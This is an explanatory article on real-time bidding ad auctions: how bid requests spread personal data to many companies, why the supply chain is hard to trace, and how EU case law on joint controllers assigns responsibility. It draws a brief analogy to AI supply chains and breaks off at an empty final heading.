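# Who answers for an automated system run by many companies: real-time bidding and AI supply chains

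## What happens in an ad auction?

Real-time bidding (RTB) is the automated auction of a single advertising slot while a web page or app loads. The publisher, which runs the site or app, offers the slot. Advertisers bid for it, and a chain of software companies between them runs the sale in a fraction of a second. Bidders want to know who is about to see the ad, so these companies send them a description of that person. Since 2018, regulators, courts and campaigners in Europe and the United States have tried to work out which of the companies is responsible for what happens to that description. AI systems raise a similar question, because one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a third may use the product on people who have never heard of the other two.

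Publishers used to sell their space directly or through simpler advertising networks. The first ad exchange, a marketplace where many buyers compete for one slot, dates from 2006. *Grounds of Complaint to the Data Protection Commissioner* (Ryan, 2018) recounts that a consortium of advertising technology firms agreed on a common method for the auctions in December 2010. This method became OpenRTB, the industry protocol that sets the format of the messages. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body, publishes the protocol through its standards arm, IAB Tech Lab. Google uses OpenRTB and also runs its own system, Authorized Buyers.

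### One visit to a health website

Suppose a reader in Dublin opens an article about treatments for depression on an ad-supported health website. As the page loads, a pop-up asks for her consent. It comes from a consent management platform, software the publisher has installed to record visitors' choices. The platform follows the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), a set of rules for collecting and passing on these choices, from IAB Europe, the trade body's European branch. The reader clicks "accept all", and the platform turns her choice into a TC String, a line of coded text that lists the purposes and companies she has agreed to. One click can cover a great many companies. *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019), by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the number on the framework's list as more than 450.

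The publisher's code then gathers details of her device and her visit, partly from cookies, and sends them to a supply-side platform, which sells ad slots for publishers. The supply-side platform offers the slot through an ad exchange. The exchange puts the details in a bid request, a message describing the slot and the reader, and sends copies to demand-side platforms, the software that bids on advertisers' behalf. Each demand-side platform compares the request with its clients' instructions and any profile it already has of her, then either returns a price or doesn't bid. The exchange picks the winning bid, normally the highest, and the winner's ad appears beside the article. According to Google, all this takes 100 milliseconds.

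A single firm may own an exchange, a demand-side platform and a data management platform (software that sorts and combines data about people from many sources), even though these are separate roles on paper. The ICO found that this overlap made it hard even for people in the market to tell which organisation was operating where.

A simplified bid request for the Dublin visit might look like this. The slot size and minimum price come from a sample in *OpenRTB Ad Request Parameters*, an exchange's guide to the format. The other values are invented.

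| Content | Field in OpenRTB | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ad slot | imp.banner | 300 by 250 pixels |
| Minimum price | imp.bidfloor | 0.03 (US dollars per thousand views) |
| Page address | site.page | healthsite.example/depression/treatments |
| Page category | site.cat | code for "Mental Health" |
| Browser and device | device.ua | Chrome on an Android phone |
| IP address | device.ip | 203.0.113.42 |
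| Location | device.geo | 53.35, −6.26 (central Dublin) |
| Browser or device identifier | user.id, or device.ifa in an app | 7f3a91c2 |
| Audience segments | user.data | woman, 25–34; runner; recently moved house |
| Whether EU data protection law applies | regs.ext.gdpr | 1 (yes) |
| TC String | user.ext.consent | a long coded text beginning "CQ…" |

Exchanges differ in which data they require and which they withhold. ConnectAd's *Bid Request Objects* requires an IP address but makes location optional. According to the ICO, Google may remove the last group of digits from the IP address, which makes it less precise. According to The MediaGrid's *Device Object*, the exchange discards requests with invalid IP addresses, and the document's example of an invalid address ends in a zero, much as a shortened address would. There is commercial pressure to include more data, because more detailed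 requests attract more bidders or higher prices.

The page category can carry the most sensitive information in the message, even though it doesn't refer to the reader. The IAB's list of categories included "Mental Health", "Sexual Health" and "Infectious Diseases" when the ICO examined it, and Google's equivalent included "Substance Abuse" and "Ethnic & Identity Groups". Companies told the regulator that in some cases the labels served only to keep ads off unsuitable pages, such as an airline's ads off reports of a crash. But the published documentation for both systems also listed targeting as a use, and the regulator thought the purpose made little difference. A company that receives the label "Mental Health" in the same message as an identifier and an IP address has health information about a particular person.

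The TC String is a label that travels with the data. Yandex's *GDPR*, a guide for companies that use the Russian firm's advertising system, describes one field that indicates whether EU law applies to the user and another that carries the string. Neither field physically prevents a recipient from doing anything, so if the Dublin reader had refused consent, the result would have depended on how each company acted on the string. The MediaGrid, for instance, removes the IP address and the advertising identifier when a user has opted out, but its rule does not mention the page address.

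Few people know how this works when they click. The ICO commissioned a survey of 2,300 people, in which 63% found it acceptable for ads to fund free content. That share fell to 36% after respondents read an explanation of real-time bidding.

### Cookie matching

The identifier in the table, 7f3a91c2, would be of little use to a bidder that had never seen it. A cookie is a short piece of text that a site stores in the browser, and the browser sends it back only to the domain that set it, so the exchange and a bidder can't read each other's cookies. The exchange may identify the Dublin reader as 7f3a91c2, while a demand-side platform that set its own cookie when she visited a shopping site last month identifies her as Q-881.

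Cookie matching gets around this. While a page loads, the exchange's code makes the browser request an invisible image or page from the demand-side platform's domain, with 7f3a91c2 in the address. The browser sends the platform's own cookie, which contains Q-881, along with the request, so the platform can record that both numbers belong to the same browser. The platform can also send its number back for the exchange to include in later bid requests. From then on, when a bid request shows that 7f3a91c2 is reading about depression, the platform adds this to its file on Q-881, alongside the shopping data. Ryan pointed out that companies could also combine such a profile with data gathered offline.

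Visitors to a web page do not see the auction. In September 2019, The Register (2019) reported Ryan's allegation that Google passed identifiers to its partners through "push pages", which loaded from a Google domain without the visitor seeing them. Each page carried a code of almost two thousand characters that, he said, singled out the visitor. He gave the finding to the Irish regulator as further evidence for his existing complaint.

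Cookies are no longer the only way to recognise someone. Google's *OpenRTB Integration* describes identifiers that publishers supply when third-party cookies and device identifiers are missing. One kind has a different value on every site, so the health website's number for the reader would not match the number a newspaper has for her. This limits what a bidder can learn from the identifier alone, but it doesn't affect the other data listed in the table. The ICO had also already noted the spread of fingerprinting, a technique that recognises a browser by its combination of settings.

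### What the losing bidders receive

If an online therapy company wins the slot, every other platform that received the request has still learned, without paying anything, that a certain browser at a certain address in Dublin opened a page about treatments for depression. Bidders use the data to decide what to bid, so it must reach them before anyone has won. *Google Settlement May Bring New Privacy Controls for Real-Time Bidding* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, adds that a recipient can collect the data without bidding. A data broker can therefore join as a buyer just to collect data. According to EFF, brokers have sold data from bid requests for tracking union organisers and political protesters, and for warrantless surveillance by government agencies.

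The number of companies that receive data from a single auction is harder to establish than campaigners' language suggests. Ryan wrote of tens or hundreds, the ICO of hundreds, and the EFF of thousands. The number surely varies by exchange and ad slot.

Contracts do limit what bidders can do with the data. Under Google's guidelines in force in 2018, a losing bidder could keep most of the data, but not the location, for up to 18 months, and only to forecast how much advertising space would be available. It could not build profiles from the data or combine the data with information from elsewhere. Buyers had to monitor their own compliance and notify Google in writing if they could no longer meet its data protection terms.

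Ryan saw several weaknesses here. The ban on profiling applied to bidders who lost, and the guidelines did not make clear what restrictions applied to the winner. More seriously, enforcement depended on buyers reporting themselves. A tool that inspects code on web pages cannot detect a recipient copying the data from its own server to a partner's, because that transfer does not go through the reader's browser. A contract gives Google grounds to expel or sue a buyer who breaks it, but Google must first discover the breach. The ICO was generally more cautious than Ryan and acknowledged that many firms had some controls, but it also concluded that contracts were poorly suited to data of this kind shared among so many companies. It had heard that Google's system was better governed than OpenRTB, or at least governed differently, but had not tested the claim.

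### The number of broadcasts

The best-known count comes from *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), which Ryan wrote at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). He estimated from thirty days of industry figures that there were 294 billion RTB broadcasts a day in the United States and 197 billion in Europe, or about 178 trillion a year in total. That came to 747 broadcasts a day for the average person in the United States and 376 in Europe. Google allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about people in the United States and 1,058 about people in Europe, though a given request would go to only some of them.

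The source of the industry figures is confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. ICCL considered its total too low because it left out Facebook and Amazon. The total also counts broadcasts, which are a poor measure of how many ads people saw, because a company may send out many requests and place few ads. The 178 trillion figure has stayed in use for lack of a better one, and *What is Real Time Bidding?* (Geoghegan, 2025), an explainer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, still relied on it.

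Google (2025) gave a newer figure of "55 million bid requests per second" in a November 2025 brief urging a US court not to order the sale of its ad exchange. That is about 4.75 trillion a day, nearly ten times the ICCL's daily total for all companies on two continents. The difference can't be read as growth, because Google did not specify what it counted as one bid request or which countries it included. Google also had a reason to stress the system's size, since it was arguing that a forced sale might break it. AdExchanger's coverage of the same case, *DOJ v. Google*, reports that Google's ad server for publishers handles some eight million ad requests a second. This is a different measure, and dividing one number by the other to estimate the audience for each slot would be guesswork.

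### Who might have to answer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An online identifier, such as a cookie number or an IP address, counts if it allows someone to single that person out, directly or indirectly. The Dublin reader's data can therefore be personal even if nobody in the auction knows the reader's name.

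A controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. Joint controllers are two or more parties that decide this together for the same operation. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company does when it stores the health website's visitor records on the publisher's instructions. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on controllers. Many companies in real-time bidding told the ICO they were controllers, although a significant number were unclear about which legal ground allowed them to use the data. Courts decide whether a company is a controller based on what it does, whatever it calls itself.

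A company can legally be a controller without ever facing a question about its conduct. Accountability requires a named party to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The Dublin reader could complain about the health website to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which has the power to fine, but she cannot name the platforms that lost the auction. The GDPR gives her the right to ask any company what data it holds on her, but she would have to ask every firm that might have received her data. Ryan observed that publishers rarely tell people who receives their data, and that the recipients do not contact them either, though the law requires them to.

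### The complaints of September 2018

On 12 September 2018, less than four months after the GDPR took effect, three people filed complaints with regulators in Ireland and the United Kingdom against Google and other advertising technology firms. They described what they had found as a "massive and ongoing data breach". Brave's *Regulatory complaint concerning massive, web-wide data breach by Google* (2018) names the three as Johnny Ryan, then policy chief at Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser; Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation; and Michael Veale of University College London.

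The complainants used "data breach" to describe what happens when every part of the system works as designed, rather than a theft or a leak. Their main argument started from Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires whoever processes personal data to keep them secure, including against unauthorised use. An exchange that sends a bid request to many companies has no technical means of controlling what they do with the data. The complainants argued that it therefore cannot keep the data secure and breaks the law with each broadcast, even if no recipient misuses the data. They also objected that companies that never meet the reader cannot obtain her consent, and that a page about depression reveals health data, for which the GDPR requires explicit consent.

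Ryan asked the Irish regulator to concentrate on whether the TCF and Google's guidelines were lawful, and to leave individual violations for later. The TCF let one company pass data to another if it had "a justified basis" for relying on the other having a legal ground. Ryan thought this amounted to trusting everyone. The framework also required a consent platform to report any company it believed was breaking the law, but said only that the platform "may" stop working with that company in the meantime, so it was free to continue. Ryan proposed removing personal data from bid requests and choosing ads by the subject of the page. The health website could still sell its slot to the therapy company, but bidders would lose the means to build profiles and the income those profiles bring.

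Brave had a commercial interest in the matter, as its opponents quickly pointed out. But Ryan drew much of his evidence from technical documents that the IAB and Google had themselves published, and anyone could look up the fields. The documents could not show how often recipients abused the data, and if Ryan was right that nobody could follow the data after the broadcast, he had no way to find out.

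In the industry's first response, Townsend Feehan, the chief executive of IAB Europe, called the complaints "a fundamental misunderstanding", according to IAPP's *IAB Europe calls complaints against the adtech industry fundamental misunderstanding*, which cites the trade magazine Adweek. IAB Europe (2019) gave its reasoning in January 2019, after the complainants had sent in further evidence. It compared the complaints to holding road builders responsible for drivers who speed. It argued that a technical standard can serve lawful and unlawful ends, and that the possibility of misuse does not prove that misuse occurs. It added that the whole purpose of the TCF was to prevent misuse. By February its tone had hardened, and it was calling the claims "intentionally damaging" to the industry and to the media that depend on advertising.

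A bidder who accepts Google's terms and then builds a forbidden profile is much like a driver who ignores the speed limit. The comparison with roads fits the broadcast itself much less well, because disclosure is how the standard normally operates. Even if every company in the Dublin auction followed OpenRTB to the letter, the reader's interest in depression would still reach all the bidders. IAB Europe had a stronger argument when it said that the complaints had the wrong target, because it wrote rules and ran no auctions. AdExchanger's May 2019 report *Irish Regulators Begin Investigating Google For GDPR Infringement* described an inquiry into Google's exchange. Regulators and courts went on to spend years considering whether a body that writes the rules must also answer for them.

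## Why could nobody see the whole chain?

The complainants of 2018 could not find out where people's data went, and advertisers had similar trouble tracing their money. In January 2018, ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, set out to learn what its members' supply chain looked like and how much of their spending reached publishers (ISBA, 2020). It needed more than two years to get a partial answer, even though advertisers were paying for the whole system.

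Part of the difficulty was technical. Each copy of a bid request ends up on a server that only its owner can inspect, and publishers multiply the copies through header bidding. *Optimizing Multi-Tier Intermediation in Programmatic Advertising* (Bădică and Bădică, 2026) describes this practice, in which a publisher offers the same impression (one showing of an ad to one person) to several supply-side platforms at once. Each platform holds its own auction and returns its highest bid, and the publisher takes the best of them. A platform may also pass the slot on to other exchanges and resellers, so a single bidder can receive the same slot several times by different routes, only one of which can end in a sale. The industry also dislikes this duplication, mainly because it wastes computing power. *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide* (Rijo, 2026) reports on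 voluntary guidelines of September 2026 that ask companies to stop sending a partner the same slot repeatedly through the same connection.

Contracts also limited what each company could see. The health website in Dublin has a contract with its supply-side platform, but probably none with the demand-side platform that bids for the online therapy company. If the therapy company wants the seller's record of a purchase, it has to ask through its agency and its own platform, and a company further along the chain may need someone else's permission to answer. ISBA's auditors had to ask up to four parties to approve the release of a single set of data about one part of a chain.

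Some companies that had the information also had a reason to withhold it. Bădică and Bădică note that intermediaries hide their costs and the percentage they take from each sale. Buyers who can't see the fees fall back on crude rules, such as blocking routes that rarely win or capping the number of intermediaries. An exchange can also keep its auction rules secret, so a publisher learns the price of a sale but not how the exchange arrived at it.

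### Following the money

The accountancy firm PwC carried out ISBA's study. Fifteen large advertisers, including Unilever and British Airways, and twelve publishers, including The Guardian and News UK, gave it access to their records. PwC also obtained data from five demand-side and six supply-side platforms. Between 1 January and 20 March 2020, the publishers showed these advertisers' ads 267 million times. For each showing, PwC tried to match the buyer's record of the sale with the seller's. It succeeded for 31 million, or 12%.

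Much of the failure came from ordinary problems with records and contracts. One company logged the date as 2019-11-11 and another as a thirteen-digit number. The revenue column had a different name in almost every file, and some companies had kept only totals, not a record of each impression. Some contracts used terms such as "gross revenue" without defining them, and some publishers' staff did not fully understand the contracts they managed. Publishers often had the right to audit their supply-side platforms but rarely used it.

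The matched impressions had passed through 290 chains, all linking the same 15 advertisers to the same 12 publishers. On average, 51p of each pound reached the publisher. PwC could assign another 34p to agencies, platforms and other technology suppliers. The remaining 15p went missing between the winning bid recorded by the demand-side platform and the revenue recorded by the supply-side platform. In individual chains, the missing share ranged from nothing to 86%. PwC listed possible explanations, including currency conversion, resale between technology companies and fees that its data did not show, but it could not tell which applied.

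Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, later argued in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the difficulty of getting data, and the poor quality of the data, mattered more than the missing 15% that most of the press coverage dwelt on. He was surely right, because the 15% describes only the sales that PwC managed to match. PwC could offer no breakdown for the other 236 million, even though the participants were volunteers from the most reputable end of the market.

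ISBA and PwC published a second study in 2023. Mi3, an Australian trade publication, reported that the unexplained share had fallen from 15% to 3%, and that common data formats, easier access to detailed logs and clearer contracts had improved matching. Critics replied that companies still could not match 96% of impressions from one end of the chain to the other. That is higher than the 88% of 2020, so the critics were probably applying a stricter test or counting against a different total. The Drum (2023) warned that the study's results might not be typical, because the participants were again premium companies and less scrupulous vendors were unlikely to volunteer.

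The ANA, the association of American advertisers, ran its own study in 2023 with 21 marketers and 12 supply-chain companies, covering $123 million of spending and 35.5 billion impressions. It concluded that 36 cents of every dollar entering a demand-side platform reached a consumer. This measure is stricter than ISBA's because, besides fees, it deducts spending on ads that nobody could see, that bots viewed, or that ran on sites built mainly to carry advertising.

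The association has since turned the study into a regular benchmark. According to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), 86 marketers had asked their suppliers for detailed logs of their own purchases by the first quarter of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier. Suppliers had given 66 of them access and permission to use the logs in the benchmark, up from 23. Fiducia, the technology company that helps produce the figures, reported in its *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) that a record 45.1% of spending reached a qualifying ad in the second quarter. But the weaker-performing advertisers still lost 22.7% of their money to impressions that nobody could measure.

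Visibility has improved for advertisers large and persistent enough to demand it. But these audits all trace payments for ads that ran, and losing bidders pay nothing, so the audits don't record them. Even if PwC had matched all 267 million impressions, it could have identified only the company that won the auction to show the Dublin reader an ad, not the others that received her data.

### The industry's own records

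The industry had started building tracing tools before ISBA's study, to stop a fraud in which a worthless site put a respected newspaper's address in its bid requests and collected the newspaper's prices. In 2017 the IAB introduced ads.txt, a public file on a publisher's site that lists the companies allowed to sell its slots. IAB Tech Lab added two more records in 2019. A sellers.json file lists everyone an exchange or supply-side platform may pay for a slot. The SupplyChain object is sent inside the bid request and lists, in order, the companies that handle the payment.

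For the Dublin visit, with invented names and account numbers, the records might look like this:

| Record | Location | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| ads.txt | healthsite.example | ssp.example, H-204, DIRECT |
| ads.txt | healthsite.example | exchange.example, S-77, RESELLER |
| sellers.json | ssp.example | H-204: healthsite.example, PUBLISHER |
| sellers.json | exchange.example | S-77: ssp.example, INTERMEDIARY |
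| SupplyChain object | Bid request | ssp.example, H-204; then exchange.example, S-77 |

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) describes how a bidder should check the sellers in a bid request. When the demand-side platform receives the request from the exchange, it looks up account S-77 in the exchange's sellers.json, which points to the supply-side platform. It then looks up H-204 in that platform's sellers.json, which points to the health website. Finally, it reads the website's ads.txt to confirm that the publisher has authorised both sellers. If any link is missing, the bidder can decline to bid.

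Even when every entry is correct, a buyer can use these records to identify the sellers, but a reader can't use them to find out who receives the request. The exchange may send the request to two hundred bidders, and none of them appears in the object because none has handled a payment. The records also omit fees.

The entries are often wrong, too. In February 2022 Vekaria and colleagues collected the ads.txt files of 251 misinformation sites and 251 other sites of similar popularity, and compared them with the exchanges' files. They found that 65% of the ordinary sites and 83% of the misinformation sites listed an account number that the exchange's file did not contain. About half of the ordinary sites described a relationship as direct when the exchange had recorded a reseller.

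The researchers call the unmatched account numbers "fabricated", which may be too strong, since a typing error or a closed account could produce the same mismatch. Conflicting descriptions of the relationship are common across the market. *Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) reports more than 26,000 account numbers, from 421 advertising networks, listed with one relationship type in ads.txt and a conflicting one in sellers.json. The cause hardly matters to a bidder, because its software has to decide within milliseconds and can't distinguish a mistake from fraud.

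To protect publishers' privacy, the standard also lets exchanges mark a seller as confidential, which removes the seller's name and domain from the file. Exchanges that dealt with none of the misinformation sites marked 0.1% of their entries as confidential, compared with 46.1% for exchanges that dealt with at least one.

Shared account numbers are a harder problem because they can pass the check and still mislead bidders. Vekaria and colleagues give the example of a sports news site that passes an exchange's vetting and receives an account number. It may legitimately use that number on its basketball site as well. But it can also lend the number to an unrelated site full of invented stories, in return for a cut of the revenue. The exchange would have rejected that site, but the account number is genuine, so it passes every basic check. A supply-side platform can create the same confusion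 by selling many unrelated sites through one account. If bidders refused every request in which the site and the account holder differed, they would shut out the basketball site too.

The researchers searched the ads.txt files of popular websites and found 79,000 account numbers shared by multiple sites, with an average of 70 sites per number. Many of these numbers belonged to groups of sites with more than one owner. The files alone could not prove that payments were being made, because any site can list somebody else's number in its own ads.txt. So the researchers loaded 669 misinformation sites in a browser, inspected the traffic, and confirmed that 297 shared accounts were in use across 38 exchanges. They also saw ads from 55 well-known brands, including Nike and Microsoft. Most of the brands that answered the researchers' letters did not know their ads were appearing on these sites,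 although several paid for a service that was supposed to prevent it.

Given these measurements, it is hard to treat sellers.json and the SupplyChain object as a literal blueprint of who trades with whom, as Bădică and Bădică do. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) attributes the problem to low adoption and a lack of enforcement, and concludes that the records can't prevent this kind of fraud by themselves. Seven years after the SupplyChain object appeared, the guidelines Rijo describes still had to call for companies to include one in every bid request.

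### What Google knew

Google was much better placed than the other companies to see the chain. It ran the leading publisher ad server, the software that decides which ad fills a slot. It also ran an exchange, AdX, and two of the main tools that advertisers used to buy space. The European Commission's *Google* (2025), the decision that closed a four-year competition investigation, concerns how Google used this position.

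According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, Google's ad server gave AdX advance notice of the best competing bid it had to beat. Suppose a rival exchange, which had to bid without knowing what AdX would do, offered €2.00 per thousand views. AdX could get that figure before its own auction and win with €2.01, even if its buyer would have paid €3.00.

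Google had given the Commission a more benign account in its *Response of 12 December 2022 to the EC's RFI 10* (2022), an answer to a request for information. The ad server took the highest price among a publisher's other booked offers and used it as the minimum for AdX. Every AdX buyer received that minimum, including those who did not use Google's tools. Google argued that this helped publishers by showing buyers which slots were worth more, and said the mechanism had ended by September 2019. The two sides disagree about whether the practice harmed anyone, but they agree that Google's systems supplied the information to AdX buyers.

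According to the same document, Google's fee could change from one auction to the next. A publisher might have agreed to give AdX 20% of its revenue. Under a feature called Dynamic Revenue Share, Google could waive its fee on a sale that would otherwise have fallen below the minimum price. From December 2016 it could also take up to 40% from a sale far enough above that minimum, while aiming to keep the average at 20%. A publisher that checked its average fee would therefore have found what its contract led it to expect. Google presented the feature as flexibility that raised publishers' total income. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, calls it covert and says that publishers could hardly have detected the pattern without Google's internal auction data.

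Publishers could also draw the wrong conclusion from accurate figures. According to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly*, the European Commission's decision found that DV360, Google's demand-side platform for large advertisers, systematically lowered the bids it sent to rival supply-side platforms. PPC Land, which draws on filings in American lawsuits as well as on the decision, describes a programme called Project Poirot that cut such bids by up to 90% from 2017. A publisher that saw low bids coming through a rival platform might reasonably have concluded that the platform itself was poor.

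The Commission concluded that Google had aimed to give AdX an advantage. Google has appealed and disputes both the market definitions and the findings about its conduct. But its own answers show that it understood its auctions well enough to adjust its fee on each sale while holding the average steady.

Google knew a great deal about prices, but its knowledge had gaps, especially about where the data ended up. It told the Commission that bidders in header auctions sometimes paid publishers less than they had offered, which it could not prevent. It relied on what current employees believed about whether Dynamic Revenue Share had been switched on by default for its customers, though a lawyer's caution may partly explain that. Nothing in the case suggests that Google could follow a bid request after a buyer had copied it to the buyer's own server.

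### Built-in and convenient ignorance

These cases differ in what it would have taken to find out the missing information. Publishers outside Google didn't know what fee it took on each sale, but Google did, and it could have told them. Competition law has already forced some disclosure of this kind. Under commitments to the French competition authority, Google began in June 2022 to tell bidders in header auctions the lowest price that would have won, as it already did for bidders on its own exchange, and the auctions continued. Likewise, an exchange that marks a seller as confidential knows whom it pays.

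It is less clear whether anyone intended the logs to be mismatched. The mismatch could have arisen by accident, since each company chose date formats and column names for its own purposes. But a company that profits from an unexplained gap has little reason to help close it, and the gap fell from 15% to 3% without any change in the basic auction. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that record-keeping caused much of the earlier gap.

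The publishers who never used their audit rights could have known more than they did, but it would be harsh to call all of them wilfully blind. ISBA says its study cost many times what the fifteen advertisers had contributed, and a small website could not pay for anything similar. The right to audit is close to worthless to such a publisher unless others share the bill. A large publisher has less of an excuse, and there is no excuse for a respected site that lends out its account number for a share of the revenue.

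Better file formats and honest entries in sellers.json would not reveal what happens to the data on a losing bidder's server. Vekaria and colleagues noted that a researcher watching from the browser usually sees only the winners of an auction, and the 2018 complaints pointed out that the exchange cannot follow a bid request after sending it. These limits came from the system's design, which the companies that wrote the protocol and ran the exchanges could have changed. They were free to adopt Ryan's proposal to remove personal data from bid requests, which would have left losing bidders with nothing worth tracing.

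## How does the law decide who answers for a shared process?

In an ad auction, the health website in Dublin installs the code, the exchange chooses which bidders receive the request, and each bidder chooses what to keep. The GDPR doesn't specify how large a part a company must play in these decisions to be a joint controller. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, developed a test in three judgments between June 2018 and July 2019. All three cases arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the definition of a controller barely changed, and the Court still applies the same test.

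### How the test developed

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, had a page on Facebook. According to BDK Advokati's *Who controls the data of fan page visitors*, Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices without telling them, and in November 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page. The company replied that Facebook was responsible for the tracking. In June 2018 the CJEU held that Facebook and the company were jointly responsible. Facebook made the main decisions, but the company could ask it for statistics about particular kinds of visitor. Agence Europe's *Administrator of a fan page on Facebook and the social network* reports that the Court reasoned that by requesting these statistics, the company was also requesting the processing of visitors' data, even though it received only anonymous totals. The CJEU's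 press release *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018) explains that the authority could therefore act against the company as well as Facebook's German subsidiary.

A month later the Court applied the same idea to an organisation that received no data. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about the people they visited door to door, including their beliefs and family circumstances. In September 2013 the Finnish data protection supervisor prohibited the religious community from collecting such data unless it followed data protection law. The community answered that the notes were its members' own affair. The Court held that the community was a controller jointly with its members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. No proof was needed that the community had access to the notes or had given written instructions about them, according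 to the ruling as reproduced on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *CJEU Case C-25/17 / Judgment*.

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) quotes the general test from this judgment. A party can be a controller if it "exerts influence over the processing of personal data, for his own purposes", and so takes part in deciding the purposes and means. Because the test depends on influence and self-interest, a company can meet it without ever looking at the data. That made the test useful in case C-604/22, which concerned IAB Europe, a body that writes rules for others.

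The CJEU set the limit in July 2019, in a case about Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook's Irish company whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account, according to vLex's *ECJ Rules Companies Using Social Plugins Are Joint Controllers*. A German consumer association objected, and the court held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook. 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, a summary by a London barristers' chambers, gives two reasons. The data could not have been sent without the button the shop installed, and both companies benefited, because the shop's goods became more visible on Facebook and Facebook obtained data it could use commercially.

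But the shop had no say in what Facebook did with the data afterwards, so Facebook alone was responsible for that. The shop's duties covered only the collection and transfer. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the shop had to tell visitors who it was and why it was collecting their data. If it relied on consent, it had to get that consent before the button sent anything.

Under the CJEU's ruling in *Case C-683/21* (2023), a Lithuanian dispute over a mobile app, companies can be joint controllers without making a common decision. Their separate decisions are enough if they complement each other and each has a tangible effect on why and how the processing happens. An ad auction works in much this way, with each company configuring its own software to fit everyone else's. The ruling therefore largely prevents a publisher and a bidder that have never dealt with each other from arguing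 that they decide nothing together.

### The Dublin visit, operation by operation

The Fashion ID method is to split a process into operations and ask, for each one, who helped to decide its purpose and means. No court has ruled on the invented visit to the health website, but the test would probably divide it like this:

| Operation | Who decides the purpose | Who decides the means | Who is responsible |
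|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the reader's consent | The publisher, which wants permission to use her data | The publisher, by choosing a consent platform; the TCF sets the format | The publisher; case C-604/22 dealt with IAB Europe's share |
| Sending her details to the supply-side platform | The publisher and the platform, which both earn from the sale | The publisher, by installing the code; the platform, by designing it | Both, jointly |
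| Broadcasting the bid request | The supply-side platform and the exchange; arguably the publisher | Mainly the exchange, which picks the recipients | The platform and the exchange; arguably the publisher |
| Matching cookies | The exchange and the demand-side platform | Both, through their code | Both, jointly; arguably the publisher, whose page sets it off |
| Deciding whether to bid | The advertiser and its demand-side platform | The platform, through its software; the advertiser, by describing its audience | Probably both |
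| Keeping the data after losing | The losing bidder | The losing bidder | The losing bidder |

Sending the reader's details to the supply-side platform closely resembles the Fashion ID case. IAB Europe read that judgment to mean that a website becomes a joint controller by letting another company collect data, but only for the collection and transfer. The advertiser, an online therapy company, is more like the education company with the Facebook page. It may never see the reader's identifier, but it tells its platform to look for people like her. IAB Europe acknowledged that the Facebook page judgment could support a strong argument for treating advertisers who target their ads as joint controllers. That reading is more persuasive because it was unwelcome to IAB Europe's own members.

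The publisher's responsibility for the broadcast is harder to settle. Fashion ID sent data to one company that it knew, whereas the health website doesn't choose the bidders and may be unable to name them. The passage of the judgment quoted on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, rules out a party's responsibility for later operations if it doesn't determine their purposes and means. But the website installed the code to have its slot auctioned, and it earns more when more bidders compete. It can also remove the code, or choose a seller that sends out less data. The publisher therefore probably shares responsibility for the broadcast, although it has much less influence over the details than the exchange does.

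### Arrangements and compensation

Under Article 26 of the GDPR, joint controllers must agree openly on who performs which duty, such as informing people or answering their requests, and must make the essence of the agreement available to those people. Härting, a German law firm, describes a local court's decision that an association of flat owners and its property manager were joint controllers. Their agreement could take any form, but they had to be able to prove that it existed. Two parties can do this easily, but the health website has no contract with most of the bidders, so an arrangement for the whole auction would have to pass from company to company or come from common rules such as the TCF.

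The reader can exercise her rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever they have agreed among themselves. This saves her from being sent from one company to another, but a company can't give her data it never had. For example, the therapy company may be jointly responsible for how its platform used her bid request, yet have no copy of the request to give her.

Under Article 82, when several companies take part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable to the injured person for full compensation. Suppose a court finds the health website and the exchange responsible for disclosing the reader's interest in depression, and values her distress at €1,000. She can collect the full €1,000 from the website, even if the exchange was mostly to blame. The website can then claim back the exchange's share, perhaps €800, but it bears the risk that the exchange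 is insolvent or hard to sue. A company escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Product liability law has a similar rule for companies that contribute to the same harm.

This rule is compatible with the Court's repeated statement that joint responsibility need not be equal. Joint controllers can take part at different stages and to different degrees, so a court or regulator has to assess each one on the facts. The differences affect what precautions a company should have taken, how large a fine it deserves and how much it must repay another company that has compensated the victim, but they do not reduce what the victim can claim from any one company.

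Full compensation still depends on identifying the processing that caused the damage. If a losing bidder builds a profile of the reader and sells it to a data broker, the website can argue that it had no part in that. The reader can reply that the damage began with the broadcast, but she would have to show that her data came from that auction rather than another. The records that could prove this are on the bidder's server.

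### If everyone is a controller

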